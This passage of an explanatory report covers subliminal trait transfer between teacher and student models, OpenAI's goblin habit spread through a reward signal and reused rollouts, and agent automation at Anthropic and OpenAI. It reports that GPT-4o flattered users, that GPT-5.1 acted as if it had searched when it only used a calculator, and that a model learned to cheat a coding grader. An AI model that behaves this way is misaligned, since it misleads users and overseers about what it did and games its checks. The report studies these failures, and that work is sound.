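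The student of the teacher that preferred dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 3.6 for owls, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The difference for owls could have been due to chance.

In a second version, the teacher had to paraphrase sentences that insulted its favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student's preference for the animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The control student was trained on paraphrases of the same insults and named dolphins 34.4 percent of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8 percent, so repetition of the word "dolphin" doesn't explain the rise.

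A teacher model with a preference for dolphins might have softened the insults when paraphrasing them. Gisler and colleagues had a second model check for this and then read the paraphrases it flagged. They found seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins, roughly 0.3 percent of the accepted sample. That seems too few to account for an 18-point rise, although no person checked whether the paraphrases as a whole were faithful.

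The study covers one small model, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. But Blank and colleagues transmitted a preference for tigers through paraphrases in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

### The LoRA critique

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a much cheaper method, freezes them and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses

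W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, r is the rank of the adapter, and α sets its strength. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 64,000. A higher rank lets the adapter make more complicated changes.

Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 training examples in each dataset. They varied the rank and the system prompts used to fine-tune and test the student. One prompt was Qwen's default, which identifies the model as Qwen, and another identified it as ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the word "wolf" after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the percentage was 8.9.

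| Prompt in fine-tuning | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | none | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With Qwen's prompt in both places, the effect peaks at rank 32, falls to 10.3 percent at rank 512, and disappears under full fine-tuning. The best rank differs between animals, and for cats it was 8.

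When the fine-tuning and test prompts don't match, rank has little effect. The 16 to 20 percent in the third row may simply be how often Qwen says "wolf" when a prompt introduces it as ChatGPT. Matching prompts don't guarantee a transfer. For cats, the rate never exceeded 1.3 percent even with the ChatGPT prompt in both fine-tuning and testing.

Nief and colleagues also switched the adapter on and off at different words. The student kept most of its preference for cats or eagles when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and mostly lost it when the adapter was active everywhere except at that word. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

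Blank and colleagues provide some independent support, since full fine-tuning did not pass on preferences in any of the three models they tried. But small differences in set-up seem to matter a lot. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Hadley and Gultepe, who had searched for good training settings, got the same model to name the target animal almost every time. Nief's team also found that plain gradient descent works about as well as methods that adjust the step size for each weight, but Blank's team could not reproduce this result and found that plain gradient descent fails.

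### More data and better settings

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right*, challenges the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps with their form of LoRA. The reply repeats the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and reproduces the rise and fall at that learning rate. When each rank is trained at its best learning rate, the low-rank models also acquire the trait.

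High adapter ranks and full fine-tuning failed to transfer preferences with 10,000 examples but succeeded with more. At 250,000 examples, preferences for owls and dogs transferred at every adapter rank tested. Full fine-tuning came close to the same strength of transfer as the data grew to a million examples. Training on the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times worked less well than training on 25,800 different ones twice.

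So "artefact" is probably too strong a word, at least for rank. A million short lists is a lot of data for an academic experiment but very little for a company that generates trillions of tokens.

The reply doesn't vary the system prompt, so it doesn't undermine the finding about matching prompts, which other work supports. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found transfer through all eight kinds of data they tested, including lists of minerals, lists of names and news summaries. But in the two tasks with written-out reasoning, the preference was weak unless the test questions also asked for reasoning.

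It is hard to judge how much this dependence protects a real model, because a company may well use similar prompts when fine-tuning a model and when releasing it. Nief and colleagues also found that for owls and wolves, the shared formatting markers of a chat can be enough to pass on the trait, even with no system prompt, though the effect for wolves was much smaller.

### What remains unexplained

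Cloud and colleagues' original experiments showed strong, consistent transfer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service but much patchier transfer with open models, and the reason is still unclear. OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. If it uses adapters, as many such services do, the results may fit Nief's account. If it adjusts all the weights, Gisler's 10,000 paraphrases were enough for GPT-4.1 nano even though 10,000 lists of numbers were too few for Qwen. The models and data also differ, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which difference matters.

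It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that experiments with an owl-loving teacher can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. Blank and colleagues report that a student of a cat-loving teacher never names cats as its least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference. The distinction matters for misalignment because a model that often mentions sabotage is less worrying than one inclined to commit it.

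It is also hard to predict which traits will be passed on. Egan and colleagues found that news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never passed on one for giraffes. Blank's steering vectors can predict some of these differences, but only for traits that someone has thought to test. Another LessWrong post, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, describes the effect as very brittle and finds no reliable way to predict which traits a given training process will pass on.

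Nearly all of this evidence comes from traits that researchers deliberately gave the teacher. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that biases that arise naturally in training may transfer differently. They could be weaker than a prompt telling a model to think about owls all the time, or they could affect its outputs more widely.

### Checking the data and choosing the teacher

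Neither people nor models can confirm that synthetic data is free of the teacher's traits by reading it. Gisler's filters were stricter than most developers would want to use, and the preference for dolphins still got through, so passing a filter is little evidence about the teacher. Content filters are still worth keeping because they remove open expressions of a trait, which Gisler and colleagues expect to be the more obvious way traits are passed on in ordinary practice.

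The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher from a different model family. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. NVIDIA's use of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models to write fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3.5 Super therefore looks fairly safe in this respect. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a base model, has it write examples, and then trains another copy of the same base model on them. Companies have good reasons to do this because their own model is often the best teacher they have, and the terms of rival models may forbid using them as teachers.

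A model may also pass on a trait by selecting training data, without writing any of it. The LessWrong reply on rank repeats an experiment in which a teacher model, given a prompt about owls, scores existing pairs of answers by how much the prompt strengthens its preference for the chosen answer. Training a small OLMo model on the top 5 percent of pairs made it mention owls more often. This matters because developers routinely use models to select data. However, the experimenters deliberately selected for the trait, and a model that selects for quality would probably favour it much less.

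If the teacher has to come from the same model family as the student, developers can test the teacher for unwanted traits and keep records of which model wrote which data, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. They can also compare the student with a control trained on a neutral teacher's data. Such tests should include the prompts used in fine-tuning and check the probabilities behind the answers. In one run described in the LessWrong reply, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave the word was already rising.

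Egan and colleagues propose a method that, unlike all of these tests, doesn't require any idea of what to look for. A suspect teacher generates datasets for several different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. A useful skill should change the weights by different amounts across tasks, while a hidden trait should change them by about the same amount. In simplified form, the method divides the average weight change in each direction by the variance of that change across tasks.

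Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill. The researchers then exaggerate the direction with the highest ratio and read what the model writes. In their tests, the model began to bring up the hidden animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing a suitable amount of the same direction suppressed the preference with little or no loss in task performance.

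This is promising, but the tests covered only rank-8 adapters on one Qwen model and preferences for animals planted with a system prompt. They didn't include traits that appear only after a trigger, which a deliberate attacker would probably use. The method also always returns a direction, so a person still has to work out whether it represents a trait or just a skill common to all the tasks.

In the invented grader example, the engineer could delete any of the hundred thousand sample answers that contain an unsupported figure. If the student comes from the same base model as the teacher, the remaining answers might still pass on some of the habit. None of these experiments tested a habit of that kind, and it may not transfer at all. Even so, generating new answers with a model that never trained under the faulty rule would be safer than filtering the old ones, and probably not much more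 expensive.

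## A rewarded habit that spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and how the habit probably passed from one model to the next. Unlike the traits in the subliminal learning experiments, which researchers planted deliberately and nobody could see in the training data, this habit arose by accident and anyone could see it. OpenAI still took about four months to find the cause, and by then it was already training the next model.

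### From an odd word to a reward signal

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Both words were still rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

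GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026 (its system card is dated 5 March), and both staff and users noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI checked where the mentions were coming from. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

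A playful prompt could explain some of this, but the mentions had also grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning that taught its models to adopt personalities. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped staff compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task without either word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to rollouts containing one of the words.

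OpenAI doesn't say why the signal favoured creatures or whether a language model gave the scores. If one did, it may have treated mentions of goblins as an easy sign of playfulness.

### The loop through fine-tuning data

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of one model, so a habit learned that way can reach a separately trained model only by some other route. OpenAI describes this happening through the reuse of rollouts. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded rollouts happen to mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures in more of its rollouts. Developers put some of those rollouts into the fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them becomes even more likely to mention creatures.

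OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models". Reinforcement learning produces many such responses, already scored.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the reuse could matter. Suppose that 1 percent of playful rollouts mention a goblin, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.1. After 20 rounds, the odds have grown 6.7-fold (1.1²⁰), and about 6.4 percent of rollouts mention one. If the next model learns from those rollouts and starts at 6.4 percent, another 20 rounds with the same reward raise the rate to about 31 percent. If it learns from answers written by people instead, it starts near 1 percent again and ends near 6.4 percent.

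When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI had applied the reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy prompt, but its models also mentioned goblins without that prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, staff tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt doubled from 4 to 8 percent, for example, the rate without it might double from 0.05 to 0.1 percent. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training under one prompt can easily change answers under others.

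Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the models on answers containing the word "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama used the word in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under the others. When the training prompt was one called Playful Mentor, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

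Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the way it answers without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that resembles the default would change this shared persona, while training under an unusual prompt would have a more local effect. Across 120 fine-tuned models covering four behaviours, the further the training prompt was from the default, measured in the model's internal activations before training, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

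This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's account, since the Nerdy prompt seems distinctive enough to have kept the goblins confined to that persona. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can remove this confinement. They first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training under a persona prompt. The gap between that prompt and the others was then 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. Fine-tuning data with some mentions of goblins might have the same effect as that earlier training. If so, reusing rollouts did more to spread the habit than the reward alone could have.

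The goblin tests used fine-tuning on examples, though, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more readily. In a separate experiment, Zhao's team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on coding problems with a grader it could cheat. The model learned to cheat under a prompt about being a programmer, then cheated in 53.6 percent of its answers under a prompt that forbade cheating.

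### Too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterwards. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt.

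Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt Codex gives the model, which suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. Outsiders found the instruction before the company explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a 28 April post by Ethan Mollick, who assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation the next day and included a command that lets users turn the habit back on.

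Tracing the odd habit to one reward signal among many took four months, which is not long for such a search but is long compared with the gaps between releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.1 from 12 November, GPT-5.2 from 11 December and GPT-5.4 from 12 March. At that pace, a fault can reach two more releases, and the training data of a third, before anyone knows where it came from.

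OpenAI gives no results from a model trained entirely after the fixes. Removing the reward should stop training from encouraging new mentions of goblins. The word filter is less certain to work, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it.

Zhao and colleagues propose a fix that acts during training. They add a penalty for changing how the model answers under its default prompt:

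total loss = loss on the new task + KL(original model ‖ trained model)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, and the researchers calculate it only under the default prompt. This penalty cut Llama's goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 percent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60 percent. A similar penalty in the coding experiment cut cheating from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent and kept most of the accuracy gain. Such a penalty might have confined the goblins to Nerdy at OpenAI, but it would have helped little if staff then copied Nerdy rollouts into the general fine-tuning data.

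### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

The concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses is a direct count, and the preference in the reward signal is also a measurement, though OpenAI doesn't give its size or the number of datasets. A signal with no preference would favour the creatures in about half of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 in favour, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1 percent of the time. The preference is therefore probably real, but it was far from universal.

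OpenAI's claim that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit is an inference, and OpenAI presents it as one. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the reward, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but this adds little evidence, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of them and removing it would have lowered the total whatever the cause.

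The evidence is weakest for the reuse of rollouts. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could certainly teach the habit, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were or trace them back to Nerdy training. But the habit grew in a model that never had the Nerdy option, so a prompt can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's account seems broadly right, though how much each route contributed is unknown.

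### Habits that are harder to count

The investigation was easy in one respect, because staff could search for a word in user conversations, rollouts and fine-tuning data. Even then, someone had to work out that the mentions of frogs weren't part of the habit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that counting phrases reveals little about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them when they are wrong. To detect sycophancy, an evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

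OpenAI had released a sycophantic model a year before its goblin report. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

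The model did well on the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. People had supplied these ratings, so human grading does not guarantee a good reward. The change was also large and sudden. If the model had become a little more agreeable with each release, as happened with the goblin habit, users might have kept liking it for much longer.

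Another fault, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1, the release in which staff first measured the goblins. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. A user would see a plausible answer and have little reason to complain. Williams and colleagues found the behaviour in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4.

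They also tested a way to catch such faults before release. The candidate model writes the next reply in real conversations from an earlier model, and an automated audit checks these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. In hindsight, the method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. It was much worse at predicting how common the behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and it was off mainly because the simulated setting didn't match the real one closely enough.

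An audit's findings also depend on what its designers count as misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March and found no new type of misbehaviour, although the model's habit of mentioning goblins had already prompted an internal investigation. Using goblins in metaphors isn't misbehaviour, so this is hardly a failure of the audit, but an audit could also miss a harmful habit that looks like a matter of style. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues review, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held up.

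Codex could help with the goblin problem because staff could check its work by counting mentions of goblins. If the problem were excessive agreement, a model or a person would have to judge each answer, and a model from the same family might rate the agreeable answers as reasonable.

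## Code and research tasks at Anthropic and OpenAI

The search for the goblins' origin was one of many research tasks that OpenAI now gives to agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published internal figures on how much of their work agents do and how often the agents succeed. The figures are large and rising fast, but most measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, which can increase greatly without helping a company build better models sooner.

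### Eight times as much code

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. In May 2026, it wrote more than 80 percent. That figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and the rest of the code includes files that other programs generated automatically.

The total amount of code has grown too. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. So most of Claude's code seems to add to what people used to write rather than replace it.

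Some of the work that language models do would not have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would not have given anyone the job.

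Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and its other estimates are much lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. In its August risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic says AI has made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

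Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to organisations, helps explain how eight times the code can go with less than twice the speed. If a fraction p of the work gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that coding takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. The researcher's work as a whole then goes about 1.5 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7. To double the overall speed, tasks that take up 57 percent of the researcher's time would have to become eight times faster. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck.

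### How often Claude succeeds

Anthropic also tracks whether Claude completes the tasks that staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

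The 76 percent success rate is based on sessions judged by another copy of Claude. The judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task and the user didn't have to correct it. A model that judges its own family's work may miss the same mistakes the agent missed, as Gemma may have done with its own translations for NVIDIA. Users who have come to trust the agent may also check its work less and so correct it less. That could explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain 50 points.

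Anthropic has a firmer test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so Anthropic could not expect a 52-fold speed-up in its real training runs.

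### Choosing the next step

A model's sense of what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic's researchers looked through Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a colleague was working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked out moments when the colleague had taken a detour that wasted time before the session got back on track. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person's or the model's next step was better.

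Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, to the person's next move 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, the figure was 64 percent. But the person had gone wrong at all of these moments, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic reports in a footnote that at 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

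By a rough calculation, a model with these two success rates would beat the researcher about 24 percent of the time if one decision in ten were a detour and the other nine were strong. It would win half the time only if about 68 percent of the researcher's decisions were detours. Real sessions also contain many middling choices, which the two samples leave out.

The judge's hindsight probably widens the gap between the two results. The judge has evidence that the detour failed and the strong move worked, but nobody tried the model's suggestion. A researcher deciding what to do next doesn't have that evidence. Researchers who always took Claude's advice would avoid some detours but give up many good moves.

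The comparison between models is more informative, because Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were tested on the same 129 moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, although with so few cases either figure could easily be off by eight points.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index, based on Epoch AI's scale, that measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" (level 4). According to Mint, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

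The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Its sharp threshold may also exaggerate the speed of the change, because a task counts towards the 26 percent only once it moves from level 3 to level 4. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to level 4 by August.

The change still matters. Much more depends on the final check once AI leads a task, as the invented grader example showed, and by August AI was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

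### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI has described its use of agents in two reports. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of agent running time, spread over several agents at once, for every eight hours of human work. This is not the same as three extra researchers for each person, because an agent that spends all night retrying a broken script adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing it.

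The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), is an update with more detail on particular tasks. By October the average had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. At their daily peak, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. The median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000 a day.

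At $2,400 a day, the total over 250 working days is $600,000, though running its own models presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the part that goes to things like computing power instead of wages. By that measure, OpenAI's research has become much more automated within a few months. But spending on agents shows only that researchers find them worth using, or that the company hasn't restricted their use.

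OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, then agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). The answer about computing power gives about 1.4 by the same reasoning. Both calculations assume that output is proportional to what the team gives up, and the choices were hypothetical. Still, both estimates are much lower than the agents' running time might suggest, given that staff run several at once.

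A few of OpenAI's observations don't rely on opinion. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although available computing power had also grown. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements to its systems. Agents seem to have taken over a good deal of routine support.

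### What agents can finish alone

In March 2026 agents completed an estimated 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. By October they completed 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
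| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, and the serving code delivers those outputs to whoever requested them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories, which are 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

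The low rate for environments matters most for later models. Environments supply the tasks and often the scoring for reinforcement learning, so a mistake in one can affect how the trained model behaves. The main danger is an environment that looks finished but rewards the wrong thing, because a failed attempt does little harm if someone notices it.

Whether a success rate of 46 percent saves time depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, instructing the agent takes 15 minutes, checking its work takes 30 minutes, and the researcher has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. At March's success rate of 23 percent, delegating takes the researcher 3.06 hours on average, slightly longer than doing the task alone. At 46 percent it takes 2.37 hours, and at 79 percent about 1.4 hours.

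In this example, delegation wastes time in March but clearly saves time by October, which may partly explain why use of agents grew so quickly. But if checking took an hour and a quarter, delegation wouldn't save time even at 46 percent. Failed attempts can also produce something useful, which would increase the savings.

Some of the rise from 23 to 46 percent may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated rather than from better models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Its September report found that agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two tasks with the highest success rates in November. Suppose agents always complete 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving tasks. If a company first delegates only serving tasks and then shifts 39 percent of the work to monitoring, the overall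 success rate rises from 25 to 46 percent without any change in the model.

Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would lower the rate. Given how much models improved on fixed tests during 2026, better models probably explain a large part of the rise. To find out how large, OpenAI would have to give its March and October models the same tasks.

The success rates in OpenAI's September report are somewhat uncertain because an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the rates exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

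OpenAI describes its agents as an automated "research intern", a goal it said it had reached by September. It means a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. Human direction is an important part of the definition, since in October the agents still failed to finish about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

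The results look considerably worse at a stricter standard of 80 percent success. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents at OpenAI meet that standard only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has a well-known benchmark that measures how long a task models can complete. Estimates based on it are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

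Part of this gap arises because METR's task times are those of generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. Benchmark tasks also need a result that a program can mark, while real research requests are often vaguer. Naam is probably right that the benchmark overstates what agents do inside AI companies. However, an 80 percent success rate is a demanding standard, and the example above suggests that a researcher can gain from an agent that fails more than half the time if its failures are quick to spot.

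### Where agents fall short

OpenAI's researchers complained that agents' work could look finished but contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting, and some called the output "AI slop". They also criticised the agents' research judgement, software quality, experiment planning and the reliability of their results. But agents had cut the time needed to build and test an experimental tool from several days to one.

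In the interviews, OpenAI researchers said people had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, those who worked on pretraining said Codex had helped produce key insights, while those who worked on later training and safety still credited people with all the main ideas. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote in the first eight months of the year.

People still choose the research direction at OpenAI, and most of them think they are better at it than the agents. One pretraining researcher who thought so had "no confidence" that this advantage would last. Anthropic argues that progress may speed up even if people keep this advantage, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents already do much of that work. The argument seems plausible for routine improvements, but the size of the speedup depends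 on how much time agents save, which people estimate poorly.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The clearest evidence of this comes from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

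The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than current agents, and these developers already knew their code so well that a model could help them less. The result is therefore little evidence of how much agents help in late 2026. But the developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because people can feel faster when the work takes less effort, and better tools don't necessarily correct that impression.

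METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero effect.

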